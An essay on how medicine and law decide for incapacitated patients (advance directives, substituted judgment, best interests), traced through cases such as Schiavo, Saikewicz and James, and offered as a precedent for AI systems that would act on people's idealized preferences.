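# Substituted judgment, best interests and advance directives as precedents for AI that acts on idealized preferences

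## Deciding for people who cannot decide for themselves

Medicine and the law use substituted judgment, best interests and advance directives to decide for people who cannot decide for themselves. In an advance directive, someone who can still decide leaves an instruction or appoints a proxy, to take effect once they no longer can. The substituted judgment standard requires whoever decides for a patient to choose as the patient would have chosen, while the best interests standard requires them to choose what is best for the patient. Some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) resemble these standards because they would have a system act on what people would want if they knew more or thought longer.

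Theresa Schiavo was 26 and living in Florida when her heart stopped on 25 February 1990. She never regained consciousness. Nursing homes kept her alive with feeding tubes. She was in a persistent vegetative state, with cycles that looked like waking and sleeping but no awareness. In May 1998 her husband Michael asked a court for permission to end life support, and her parents opposed him. Schiavo had left no written instructions. A Florida appeal court upheld the trial judge's order allowing life support to end (*In Re Guardianship of Schiavo*, 2001, opinion by Judge Altenbernd).

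Someone deciding for her could begin with the few oral remarks she had made about dying to friends and family. She grew up Catholic but did not attend mass regularly, and she had no religious adviser who could have told the court what her faith meant to her.

The court instead set out to determine what Schiavo would have said. Altenbernd asked whether, after ten years in this state, with no hope of a cure and enough money to live on indefinitely, she would choose to keep the tubes or let a natural death take its course.

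Altenbernd took care to separate what Schiavo would have chosen from what was good for her. Beverly Tyler, who ran Georgia Health Decisions, had testified about surveys in which most people said they would not want such treatment to go on indefinitely without a reasonable prospect of cure. Altenbernd doubted that this was relevant and worried that a judge might use it to make a best interests decision. The worry is a little odd, because what most people would choose is at best indirect evidence of what is good for any of them, but it is weak evidence of what one of them would have chosen. But the judges wanted evidence about Schiavo herself. They required it to be "clear and convincing", with any doubt resolved in favor of life, and they thought her few remarks, along with other evidence about her, met that test. Her life support ended on 18 March 2005 and she died on 31 March, according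 to *Terri Schiavo case*, a Wikipedia article.

### Decision-making capacity

Nobody doubted that Schiavo was unable to decide. With most patients the matter is less plain, and everything else depends on it, because a surrogate has no business deciding for someone who can still do it. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. (Some lawyers and philosophers say "competence" and mean the same thing.)

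In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for capacity. A person lacks capacity in a matter if, at the time in question, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Any one of these inabilities is enough. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the loss may be partial or temporary, and a person may lack capacity in one matter but have it in another. For example, a man may be unable to decide about heart surgery but able to decide what to have for lunch or who should visit him.

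A person's capacity to decide can depend on the time and setting as much as on the decision. A drug can leave a patient confused for some hours but clear-headed before the next dose, and a woman with moderate dementia may follow a conversation at home but not in front of strangers. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland 2020) recommends assessing people under the most favorable conditions. Doctors once relied on general tests of orientation, in which a patient might have to say where she was or count down from 100 in sevens. A bad score on such a test is poor evidence that she cannot decide about a particular operation.

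Understanding requires more than repeating the facts. Hawkins and Charland describe an elderly woman whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet. She could repeat what they had told her, including that they thought she might die, but would then talk about what she was going to do once her feet had healed. She did not believe that the information was about her. Theorists call the missing ability appreciation, and most list it with understanding, reasoning and the ability to express a choice.

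These abilities come in degrees, but a patient must be judged either able to decide or not, since somebody must have the final say. Theorists disagree about where to put the line. Some would require more ability of a patient who refuses a safe, life-saving treatment than of one who accepts it, because a mistaken refusal does much more harm. Critics reply that abilities do not change with the stakes. A cooking student who gets nine omelets in ten right is equally skilled whether her breakfast or her place at chef school depends on the next one. The critics seem right about ability, but their point leaves open whether more protection is reasonable when the stakes are high.

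There is wider agreement that a strange choice does not prove incapacity. Under the English act an unwise decision is not enough, and clinicians generally assess how a patient reached a decision rather than what she decided. The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert object, citing the case of a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of fear, though she consented to it once before and it helped her. They would find her incompetent because most reasonable people would judge the refusal irrational. Hawkins and Charland report that many theorists reject this solution because it would let majority opinion overrule anyone with unusual values. However, the usual rule protects some choices that the patient might have made differently with less fear.

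### Surrogates and guardians

A surrogate is anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity. A guardian is a surrogate appointed by a court, with powers and duties set by law. The current American model statute is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), which binds only in states that adopt it. It recognizes two other kinds of surrogate. One is an agent, whom the patient appoints in advance. The other is a default surrogate, a relative or friend who can act without going to court if the patient has no agent or guardian.

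Appointing an agent requires less mental capacity than giving instructions about treatment. A woman may want her son to decide for her, and understand what that would mean, but be unable to follow the risks and benefits of a treatment. She can then appoint him, even though she cannot make a valid written refusal of specific treatments.

The model act ranks default surrogates. Anyone the patient has picked informally comes first, followed by the spouse, then adult children and parents equally, then a live-in partner, siblings and more distant connections. Any adult who has shown special care for the patient and knows her values comes last. The Uniform Law Commission defends the ranking with research showing that Americans usually choose a spouse as their agent, with children the most common second choice. The choice of surrogate therefore relies on a guess about what people would want, even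 before any treatment is discussed. The commission admits that the ranking will fit some people badly. It still preferred a fixed list to letting doctors pick the surrogate, partly because surrogates are a check on doctors, and a doctor who was free to choose could pick the relative who agrees with him.

Patients keep a veto over who decides for them even after they have lost capacity. If a man with dementia makes it clear that he does not want his brother to decide for him, the brother may not, even if the man cannot give a good reason or understand the treatment at issue.

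In Schiavo's case, a judge acted as the surrogate. Michael Schiavo was her guardian, but he also stood to inherit what remained of a malpractice award. If he divorced her before she died, her parents would presumably inherit it instead. Each side suspected the other's motives, but the appeal court found no evidence that either was after the money. Because of the dispute and the appearance of a conflict of interest, Michael asked the trial court to make the decision.

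### People who once had capacity and people who never did

Others could try to work out Schiavo's wishes from her first 26 years of life. Philosophers call patients like her formerly competent. The group also includes people with advanced dementia and, temporarily, anyone under a general anesthetic. Other patients, such as infants and adults with very severe cognitive disabilities from birth, have never been competent.

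The distinction matters because substituted judgment requires evidence of the person's own values. An older Utah statute, as published by Justia, limited the standard to adults "who previously had the capacity" to make health care decisions. There is no such evidence for a newborn. To decide what she would choose if she had capacity, a surrogate would have to invent an adult character and values for her, and could invent ones that supported whatever choice the surrogate preferred. The usual conclusion is that best interests is the only standard available for people who have never had capacity.

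Some patients who cannot make a medical decision still have values that should inform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a child, or an adult with a mild intellectual disability, who cannot follow a complicated medical choice but who loves painting or dancing and is close to particular people. One treatment might leave her unable to dance. A surrogate who wants what is best for her has to see the options from her side, which closely resembles substituted judgment. But if she values something that would wreck everything else she cares about, and cannot see this, her surrogate should protect the rest. The surrogate is serving her good, of which her values are a large part, and does not claim to be carrying out her decision.

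### The order of priority, and the reason for it

Put together, these ideas give a ranking that most writers on medical ethics accept and that much American law follows:

1. If the patient left an advance directive that covers the situation, follow it.
2. If not, use substituted judgment, working from her past decisions and values.
3. If that is impossible, because she never had capacity or because nobody knows what she valued, choose what is in her best interests.

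Under the model act, agents and default surrogates must use roughly this ranking. They follow the patient's directions and her other known goals, preferences and wishes, and turn to her best interest only when they cannot reasonably find these out. The act blurs the ranking in places. Wishes that a patient expresses after losing capacity can also count at the second step, and at the third step the surrogate must give "primary consideration" to what she is communicating now, in words or otherwise.

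The argument for the ranking starts with patients who can decide for themselves. A doctor must accept a capable patient's refusal even when the doctor is sure that it is bad for her, so respect for her autonomy (her authority over her own life) comes before concern for her welfare. Defenders of the ranking add that she keeps this authority after she loses capacity. If they are right, the surrogate should follow the choice she made or, if she made none, work out what she would have chosen, and decide by her welfare only when neither is possible. Philosophers call the claimed authority of her earlier choice over her later treatment "precedent autonomy."

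The argument is most open to objection when it moves from a patient's own decision to a reconstructed one. A capable patient who refuses surgery makes the decision herself and can later change her mind. An advance directive is also her own decision, but she can't revise it once she loses capacity. A reconstructed choice is someone else's conclusion about what she would have decided, and she can't revise that either. Even if the conclusion is a very good one, it takes some argument to show that acting on it respects her autonomy in the sense that made her refusal binding.

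The ranking also developed around patients like Schiavo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law first developed directives and substituted judgment for conditions such as the persistent vegetative state, in which the patient has no present interests that could conflict with her earlier ones. A patient with dementia can have such interests. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, a contented woman with Alzheimer's disease, had earlier refused the treatment that would keep her alive.

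Some legislatures reject all or part of the ranking. In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal of treatment stands, but every other decision for a person without capacity must be in that person's best interests. The decision-maker must consider her past wishes, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her, in working out what those interests are. Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026) reports that Oklahoma has adopted its own version of the uniform act, under which no one may withhold the food and liquids a patient needs to live unless her directive specifically calls for it. For this decision, the rule requires a choice the patient actually made, so on its face it would have kept Schiavo's feeding tube in place, whatever a court believed she would have chosen.

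### Idealized preferences

Idealized preferences are what a person would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or more reflection. Suppose a woman with a shellfish allergy orders a soup without knowing that it contains shrimp stock. If she knew, she would want something else, and that is her idealized preference. Other cases depend on reflection. A man who has just quarreled with his boss wants to resign tonight, but after a week's thought he would want to stay. This kind of improvement is harder to define than supplying a missing fact, because we have to decide how much thinking is enough and what counts as doing it well.

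Several proposals would have AI systems act on preferences of this kind, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, in which the AI works out what people would want. The legal standards look like a precedent because they too rely on a choice that nobody has actually made. Schiavo never decided what should happen after ten years in a vegetative state. To decide for her, the court had to imagine her awake and able to assess her own condition, which that condition made impossible. It is common for people to leave as little guidance as she did. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, note that most people write no directive, and that the directives people do write often fail to cover the situation that arises. Courts, families and doctors therefore routinely act on hypothetical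 choices, and they have rules about who may do so and on what evidence.

Surrogates, however, get their authority only when a person cannot decide, while an AI that served idealized preferences might act for people who can. The woman in the restaurant is awake, and a waiter could tell her about the stock. The man with the resignation letter has capacity, and the law would let him send it. How far do the standards for deciding on behalf of patients support such an AI, and how far do they count against it?

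## Substituted judgment: what the person would have chosen

English judges developed substituted judgment to decide questions about money, 160 years before an American court used it in a case about a respirator. In the early nineteenth century, a court could spend a "lunatic's" property only for the lunatic's own benefit. The bioethicists Phillips and Wendler explain in *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014) that this rule stopped judges from giving money to close relatives in need, even when the owner would clearly have wanted them to have it. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the court still approved a gift to someone the owner had no duty to support. The Massachusetts judge Liacos writes in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977) that the court put itself in the owner's place, as nearly as it could, and acted on the motives that would have moved him.

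The doctrine suited decisions about property because people with property tend to leave a record of whom they helped and what they planned, and a judge who guesses wrong costs the owner only money. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re duPont* (1963) concerned a ward whose guardians wanted to make large gifts to the ward's children and grandchildren, partly to reduce estate taxes. The court had little to guess because the ward had intended to do much the same before losing capacity.

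In 1969 a Kentucky court applied the doctrine to a medical decision. In *Strunk v. Strunk* it allowed surgeons to remove a kidney for transplant from a man who could not consent. According to Liacos, the judges reasoned that donor and recipient would both benefit because of their relationship, and that the donor would therefore have agreed if he could. The court thus inferred what the donor would have wanted from what was good for him, whereas the English court in *Whitbread* started with what the owner would have wanted and used that to decide what to do.

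### Quinlan and Saikewicz

On the night of 15 April 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for at least two 15-minute periods. She survived in a persistent vegetative state, as Schiavo later did, and experts believed she would die without a respirator. Her father asked the New Jersey courts for authority to have it disconnected.

The state's Supreme Court agreed in 1976, on condition that the family consulted her doctors and an ethics committee. It held that Quinlan's constitutional right of privacy covered refusing such treatment, and that she should not lose this right just because she could not consciously exercise it. The court reasoned that the only practical way to preserve the right was to let her guardian and family judge whether she would have used it. It added that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves.

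Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to make such a choice. He was 67, with a mental age of about two years and eight months, and he had lived in Massachusetts institutions since 1923. He communicated by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors diagnosed an acute leukemia that is always fatal. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40 percent chance of remission, which would probably last two to thirteen months. It would also make him very sick, and staff might have to restrain him for long periods while the drugs went into his veins. Without treatment he would probably die in weeks or months, with little pain. His two sisters chose not to be involved.

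A probate judge weighed these facts and ordered doctors not to give the chemotherapy. The state's highest court upheld the order in July. Saikewicz died in September, without pain, and the court published its reasons the following year.

Liacos, who wrote the court's opinion, began with equality. A competent patient may refuse a treatment that will hurt her and only briefly delay her death. If nobody could ever refuse it for an incompetent patient like Saikewicz, he would have fewer rights than she has, and the state would be treating his life as worth less than hers. He therefore had the same right to refuse, and the court had to find a way for him to use it. It chose substituted judgment, under which the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual" as one of the facts.

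That qualification decided the case. Most leukemia patients who can choose for themselves choose chemotherapy, and the probate judge had counted this in favor of treatment. Liacos thought this a poor comparison because those patients know why they are suffering, and hope makes it bearable. A majority's choice could tell us about Saikewicz only if people were asked whether they would agree to something unexplained and painful, in a strange place, possibly tied down, for a benefit they could not grasp.

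This reasoning about Saikewicz's treatment is humane, and the outcome seems right, but it is much less clear that the reasoning has anything to do with what he would have chosen. Quinlan's father could draw on years of knowing his daughter well, but Saikewicz had never had adult values for anyone to consult. Liacos therefore had to imagine someone who could understand chemotherapy and who cared about what a man with no understanding of it would go through, which describes any decent stranger. The guardian the court appointed to investigate the case had recommended withholding treatment because he thought this was in Saikewicz's best interests, and he gave nearly the same reasons.

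Thomas Gutheil and Paul Appelbaum criticized substituted judgment in a 1983 article subtitled "Best Interests in Disguise". Harmon (1990), in *Falling Off The Vine*, examined the doctrine as a legal fiction, something the law treats as true although everyone knows it is not. The Massachusetts courts nevertheless kept using it, and by 2014 they had applied it to sterilization, abortion, feeding tubes, dialysis and antipsychotic drugs, according to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014).

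### What the question changes and what it keeps

Saikewicz is an extreme case, but the question his judges asked is hard to state exactly for any patient. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide substituted judgment into a "counterfactual question", about what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances if they had capacity, and a moral claim that this is the right decision. The counterfactual question looks like an everyday one. To work out whether Anna would have walked to work had it been raining, we keep Anna and her office as they were, add rain, and usually get an answer.

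Capacity is harder to add because adding it would change other facts about the patient too. Phillips and Wendler report an objection involving a stroke patient. If she were competent, she presumably would not have had the stroke, and so would have no reason to take medicine for it. Nobody wants her surrogate to refuse the medicine on that ground, so the surrogate has to imagine her with her capacity restored but the damage that took it away still present, a combination that may never occur in nature. The surrogate must also keep the prognosis the same and, if the Massachusetts court was right, take into account that the patient will undergo the treatment without understanding it.

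What a patient wants may also depend on who has to decide. A competent patient on a ventilator might ask her doctors to switch it off, but not want her daughter to have to give that instruction and wonder for years whether she had killed her mother. If we imagine the patient choosing for herself, we leave out the person who actually has to choose, whom the patient may have cared about a good deal.

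The surrogate still has to decide which values and habits of mind the imagined patient should have. *Spring, Matter of*, a Massachusetts case from 1980, shows how much the outcome can depend on that choice. Spring had irreversible dementia and no kidney function, but was otherwise in fairly good health. Dialysis gave him dizziness, cramps and headaches. *Spring, Matter of* records that he sometimes kicked the nurses and pulled the needles out of his arm, and that staff controlled him with heavy sedation. He had expressed no wishes about such treatment while competent. His wife and son thought he would want to stop, and according to the Massachusetts Appeals Court (1979), the trial judge found that this was his wish.

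The counterfactual question has at least three readings for a patient like this.

| Who is choosing | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The present self, lucid for a moment | He can understand, weigh and answer | What he cares about now, his illness, and the confusion he will return to |
| The earlier self, told of the present situation | He learns his condition, his prognosis and what treatment involves | What he cared about when he last had capacity, and his usual way of deciding |
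| A fully informed and reflective self | He knows everything relevant, reasons well and has time to think | Whatever part of his outlook survives the thinking |

Spring's record is too thin to show the difference, so suppose another man, Ray, is in the same position but left a fuller record. Ray used to say he would put up with any treatment to see his grandchildren grow up. He was proud of never giving up. He was also a bad judge of odds and tended to think doctors were too gloomy. Now he does not recognize his grandchildren, and dialysis frightens and hurts him.

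Suppose the present Ray became lucid for a moment. He understands that dialysis keeps him alive, and he knows how it feels. These days he cares about being comfortable and left in peace. He also realizes that by the next session he will have forgotten what the needles are for. He would probably choose to stop dialysis.

If Ray as he was before the dementia were told the same facts, he would choose to carry on. He always said he would, and on hearing that the dementia is irreversible, he would think that doctors have been wrong before.

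A fully informed and reflective Ray would accept that he will not recover. He might see that he had wanted to live longer to spend time with his grandchildren, and that living longer can no longer give him this. But one granddaughter is flying home next month, and he can see what a last visit would mean to her. He would have dialysis until after her visit, and then stop.

So Ray wants to stop today, to carry on indefinitely, or to carry on for a month, depending on which version of Ray we consult. These answers are uncertain too. If lucidity brings back his memories of the grandchildren, the present Ray may start to want what the earlier Ray wanted. On reflection, Ray might instead have concluded that refusing to give up had always been the point.

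The ambiguity did less harm with unconscious patients like Quinlan and Schiavo, because imagining either of them lucid for a moment meant imagining her as she used to be. With dementia, the first two readings can lead to different decisions, and the usual wording of the standard fits both.

### An answer that the facts do not settle

In a 2007 article, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen objected that the standard does not determine an answer, which they called a fundamental problem. Surrogates often lack evidence and often guess wrong, but the objection would hold even if they had all the evidence. Someone who knew everything about Ray still could not say what he would choose until we specified which version of Ray we meant.

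Even after we have picked one, his choice may depend on how the options are described. Many people like an option more when a doctor describes it as avoiding a harm than when the same doctor describes it as gaining a benefit. The earlier Ray might therefore accept dialysis that "prevents death from kidney failure" and turn down dialysis that "adds some months in a nursing home". The standard doesn't determine which wording the imagined conversation should use. Some choices also aren't settled by a person's values. Phillips and Wendler give the example of someone choosing among five favorite restaurants, who simply picks one because her values don't favor any of them.

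Defenders can reply that the readings often agree. A lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness, for example, would refuse a blood transfusion on almost any version of the question. They can also remove much of the vagueness by requiring surrogates always to ask what the patient would have chosen as she was when she last had capacity. But they would then have to justify choosing that version of her over the others. "Do what the patient would have wanted" gives no reason to do so, because each version has some claim to be the patient. This seems to me the more serious half of the objection, since better evidence would not help with it.

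Phillips and Wendler respond by no longer defining substituted judgment as the choice the patient would have made. On their "endorsed life" account, a surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. Guessing what she would have chosen remains a useful rule of thumb, because people mostly choose in line with what they value. When that guess conflicts with her values, the surrogate should follow her values.

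Phillips and Wendler give the example of a patient who always avoided needles and now needs intravenous antibiotics. She would have refused them. If she avoided needles because her religion forbids piercing the body, doing so was part of the life she endorsed, and her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse. But if she was simply afraid, thought the fear baseless, and regretted never getting over it, the surrogate should accept the antibiotics. Phillips and Wendler think that repeating what she herself regarded as a mistake shows her no respect.

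Uncomfortably, this means that doctors would have had to accept the frightened patient's refusal while she had capacity, whatever the reason for it, but once she passes out they may give her the drug she would have turned down. Phillips and Wendler reply by distinguishing two meanings of respect for autonomy. One is respect for liberty, which means leaving people to make their own decisions, good or bad. The other is letting people's own values shape how their lives go. An unconscious patient who left no instructions cannot have liberty, since she has no decision for others to respect. Hospital staff who left an unconscious crash victim untouched would not be interfering with him, but they would not be respecting his liberty either, though his values can still guide how they treat him.

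The reply works well when the patient told people that she regretted her fear, but less well when a surrogate only suspects that she regretted it, because somebody who wants the treatment to go ahead can mistake almost any refusal for fear. Phillips and Wendler do reduce this problem. They give advance directives priority, so the patient could have protected her refusal by writing it down. They also confine their discussion to patients who cannot express a view or who do not object to the treatment, which excludes Ray, who pulls his needles out.

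The endorsed life account does better than the original because it relies on attitudes the patient really had, so nobody needs to imagine a conversation. It also settles which values count when someone has changed her mind. A surrogate for a woman of 60 should use the values she held at 60, not those she had given up since she was 30. But the account doesn't always fix the answer, because most people endorse several things that can conflict. Ray valued both persistence and time with his family, and he never had to say which mattered more. Phillips and Wendler accept that several options may be equally consistent with the life a patient endorsed, and they suggest that surrogates may find it a relief not to have to look for a single right choice. That may well be so, but the choice among those options is still the surrogate's.

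### Why a choice that nobody made should count

Even if we knew for certain that a patient would have refused treatment, we would still need to defend the moral claim that this hypothetical refusal should guide their care. If your neighbor would have sold you his car last week for a fair price, but you never asked, the car is still his. Likewise, a competent patient who would have agreed to treatment but never did has not given doctors permission. Defenders of substituted judgment need to explain why hypothetical decisions should count differently when patients cannot decide.

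The philosopher Daniel Brudney pressed this question in a 2009 article that Phillips and Wendler discuss at length. A patient needs a surrogate because he cannot currently exercise his will. Brudney writes of one such patient, Bill, that "The will is not in the picture." Doing what Bill would have chosen is therefore not the same as obeying him, so the rule that doctors must obey competent patients cannot justify it.

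Brudney still thinks the hypothetical choice matters, because of what he calls authenticity. Bill has led a life with its own commitments and habits. If his treatment fits them, his life stays more coherent than it would if strangers ran the rest of it on other principles. What he would have chosen is a good guide to which treatment fits.

Authenticity is easier to outweigh than a patient's actual decision. A competent patient's refusal stands even if it is foolish and upsets the whole family. On Brudney's view, the fact that a treatment would be out of character for Bill is one consideration, alongside Bill's best interests and the interests of the people close to him. Brudney allows that a person's authentic choices sometimes rest on false beliefs or poor reasoning, and in those cases it may be right to do what is best for the person.

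Phillips and Wendler accept that the patient's will is absent but locate the value of substituted judgment elsewhere. They describe a man who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, grew angry and ignored their interests. Afterward he always apologized and wished he had behaved better. To continue the life he led, a surrogate would have to ignore his family too, and it is hard to see whom that would benefit. They conclude that the life someone valued has more authority than the life he happened to lead, and that we should be very reluctant to override it.

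Brudney's more recent article, *Substituted Judgment and The Paradigm Case Mistake*, goes some way to meet this. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, explain that he now measures authenticity on four scales:

- how unified the patient's outlook was over time;
- how well its parts fitted together at any one time;
- how far the patient affirmed it on reflection;
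- how committed the patient was to it.

A devout, longtime Jehovah's Witness scores high on all four. Another man converted recently, is not especially devout, and has belonged to several other faiths. Both would refuse a transfusion, and the ordinary standard gives both refusals equal weight. Brudney thinks the devout man's hypothetical refusal nearly settles the matter, while the recent convert's may carry relatively little weight.

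Grading people this way is somewhat unattractive. It favors those who have always believed the same thing, yet a man may convert late in life because he has finally thought hard about religion. If the convert were awake, his refusal would bind his doctors as firmly as anyone's. Brudney can answer that a refusal binds because the patient makes it, and the convert has not made one. His doctors have only evidence about what mattered to him, and less of it than they would have for a lifelong believer. I think this answer succeeds unless he refused in advance. A card in his wallet refusing blood would be an actual decision, and authenticity would be irrelevant.

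If Brudney is right, respect for autonomy no longer supports ranking substituted judgment ahead of best interests, and the ranking loses much of its justification. Moore and colleagues read Brudney as suggesting that authenticity is part of what is good for a person. In that case, substituted judgment is one way of serving the patient's interests and has to be weighed against others. They report that even commentators who share his doubts are reluctant to abandon the standard. They also wonder whether families should keep asking what the patient would say even if no accurate answer is available, because struggling with the question together may have some moral value.

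### Capacity restored, values left alone

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate imagines the patient with the capacity she has lost and with the facts about her condition that a doctor would tell a competent patient. The surrogate must not also imagine her as wiser, because competent patients are allowed to make unwise decisions. Liacos wrote that the court's aim was to discover what the patient wanted, whether or not most people would think it prudent.

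The reflective Ray, who keeps going for one more month, may have the best answer of the three. But a surrogate who adopts it because Ray would have come round to it after long thought has gone beyond the standard. So has one who corrects Ray's optimism about doctors when Ray saw nothing wrong with it. The endorsed life account permits more correction than the usual reading does, but only on the basis of the patient's actual attitudes. A surrogate may set aside the woman's fear of needles because she had already disowned it, but may not set aside a fear because the surrogate thinks she would have disowned it after more thought.

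Idealized preferences allow that kind of improvement. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness needs blood, and his surrogate is a sister who left the faith after years of reading. She knows how his mind works and is convinced that the same books would have persuaded him to leave too. She may be right, but he never read them, so under substituted judgment she must refuse the transfusion.

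## Best interests: what is good for the person

If the sister of the unconscious Jehovah's Witness had to act in his best interests, she could consent to the transfusion without claiming that he would have agreed to it, but she would have to show that it was good for him. He will die without it, but he believes that God forbids him to take blood, and he has built his life around his faith. She would have to decide whether his faith makes the transfusion worse for him or only explains why he would refuse something good.

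Under the generic version of the standard, a surrogate chooses what a reasonable person would want, based on goods that nearly everyone shares, such as freedom from pain, comfort and the recovery of lost abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this version to the fact that people mostly used the standard when they knew little about the patient. The idea of what is best for someone does not require it. Under the individual version, the surrogate also counts the patient's own values and tastes as part of what is good for him. For example, the British judge Hale (2013) wrote in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* that it cannot be in a patient's best interests to give him food he dislikes when other food is just as nutritious.

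### Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act

Parliament chose the individual version for England and Wales, but it did not define best interests. Section 1 of the Act, which Mental Health Law Online reproduces in *MCA 2005 s1* (2005), presumes that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. After that, anyone deciding for the person must work through section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which amounts to a checklist:

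1. Do not judge merely by the person's age, appearance, condition or behavior.
2. Ask whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when.
3. Involve her in the decision as far as is reasonably practicable.
4. If the treatment is keeping her alive, do not act from a desire to bring about her death.
5. Consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity. Consider also the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and anything else she would have taken into account.
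6. Where it is practicable and appropriate, consult the people she named, those who care for her or take an interest in her welfare, and anyone with legal authority to decide for her.

The first of these steps stops a doctor from assuming that a physically disabled patient must have a poor life. The second may show that the decision can wait until she can make it herself. The fourth applies even to someone who wants her to die because they feel compassion for her, but it does not oblige doctors to continue treatment that does her no good.

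The fifth step includes most of what a surrogate would need for substituted judgment. Hale explains that the Act closely follows a 1995 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The commission wanted the test to contain "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'", including any concern the person would have had for others. But the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe an objective test in which no factor has priority over another and what the person would have wanted does not settle the matter. They add that a carefully considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight.

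These remarks are consistent if no factor automatically overrides the others but some weigh more in a given case. A decision-maker who has completed every step must still decide how much weight to give each factor, and two conscientious people could disagree. The Act partly allows for this, because a doctor or relative complies by reasonably believing that the decision is in the person's best interests, whereas a court must be satisfied that it is.

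### David James

The UK Supreme Court first considered the Act in the case of David James, a musician of more than 50 years. He went into hospital in May 2012 with a problem that doctors soon solved, but he caught an infection and never left critical care. He had a stroke and a cardiac arrest, and depended on a ventilator. By November he could not make decisions about his treatment, but he kissed his wife when she leaned over him, smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper, and seemed to enjoy the videos on his son's phone.

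The hospital wanted a court to declare that, if he got worse, it could withhold three treatments: strong drugs for dangerously low blood pressure, a machine to filter his blood, and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). All three can be very unpleasant, and CPR can break ribs. His doctors all agreed that the treatments would not be in his best interests. His family pointed out that he had survived every infection so far, and they thought he would want to keep fighting, as he had fought cancer.

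The trial judge, Peter Jackson, refused the hospital's request for a declaration. He thought James could "recover" by regaining a quality of life that James himself would find worthwhile, even if he did not return to good health. James then deteriorated sharply. The Court of Appeal granted the declaration on 21 December, and James died ten days later.

Two of the appeal judges gave different reasons. Sir Alan Ward held that if James had thought about it fully informed, he would have had to recognize that treatment was futile and burdensome and that he would never go home. His wishes therefore had to give way to his medical interests. Lady Justice Arden began with James's wishes, but if there was any doubt about them, she would assume he would act as a reasonable person would. She thought a reasonable person would refuse treatment.

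Ward appealed to James's idealized preferences when he imagined James better informed and concluded that this James would have to accept the doctors' view. But James could have known every fact in his medical notes and still wanted more time with his wife. Ward called a treatment futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least easing the underlying disease, which assumes that a few more weeks of family visits do not count as a benefit. To hold Ward's "fully informed" view, James would have needed to share that assumption as well as learn the facts.

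Hale, writing for all five Supreme Court justices, disagreed with both judges insofar as they were asking what a reasonable patient would think. The purpose of the test, she wrote, is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view." Decision-makers must consider his social and psychological as well as medical welfare, what the treatment involves and what it is likely to achieve. They must also put themselves in his place, ask what his attitude to the treatment is or would be, and consult the people close to him. A treatment can benefit him without affecting his disease, and others may not dismiss his life as worthless if he would find it worthwhile. A commentary from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, welcomed the ruling because it put the actual patient's view ahead of a theoretical reasonable patient's.

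Even so, Hale upheld the Court of Appeal's decision. By 21 December James had little prospect of regaining even the limited life he had enjoyed in November, and CPR would probably have left him worse off. Hale took his point of view seriously but weighed it alongside other considerations, and said she would probably have ruled out CPR on the earlier evidence too, although the family believed he would want to keep fighting.

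### Three tests for Claire Conroy

English courts combine wishes and welfare in a single judgment. The New Jersey Supreme Court separated them in 1985 in the case of Claire Conroy, nine years after it decided Karen Quinlan's case. Conroy was 84 and lived in a nursing home. She had severe dementia, could not speak, and could not swallow enough to live without a feeding tube. She pulled at the tube, sometimes moaned when staff moved her, and occasionally smiled when somebody combed her hair. Her nephew and guardian wanted the tube removed, and testified that she had avoided doctors all her life. She died with the tube in place before the litigation ended.

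In *Matter of Conroy* (1985), the New Jersey judge Schreiber set out three tests for nursing-home residents like Conroy, who have severe and permanent impairments and probably no more than about a year to live. A guardian who met any one of these tests could stop treatment.

| Test | Evidence of what she wanted | Suffering required |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Clear proof that she would have refused | None |
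| Limited-objective | Some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused | Unavoidable pain, with burdens that markedly outweigh what she still enjoys |
| Pure-objective | None | The same balance, and pain so severe and persistent that treatment would be inhumane |

To measure the burdens, the guardian takes the pain of the patient's life with treatment and subtracts the pain she would probably feel if treatment stopped. The guardian then compares the remainder with the patient's physical pleasure, emotional enjoyment and intellectual satisfaction. The subtraction could matter a good deal in a case like Conroy's, because her doctors expected her to die of dehydration in about a week, perhaps painfully, if her feeding tube were removed.

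The less a guardian knows about what the patient wanted, the more suffering the guardian must show. For the first test, Schreiber would accept a living will, conversations, religious beliefs, or a consistent pattern of medical decisions as evidence, but he warned that an offhand remark by someone young and healthy would not be clear proof twenty years later. Evidence too vague for that test might satisfy the second. Even under the third, a guardian may not stop treatment if the patient had asked to be kept alive regardless of pain. In doubtful cases, Schreiber preferred to err on the side of preserving life.

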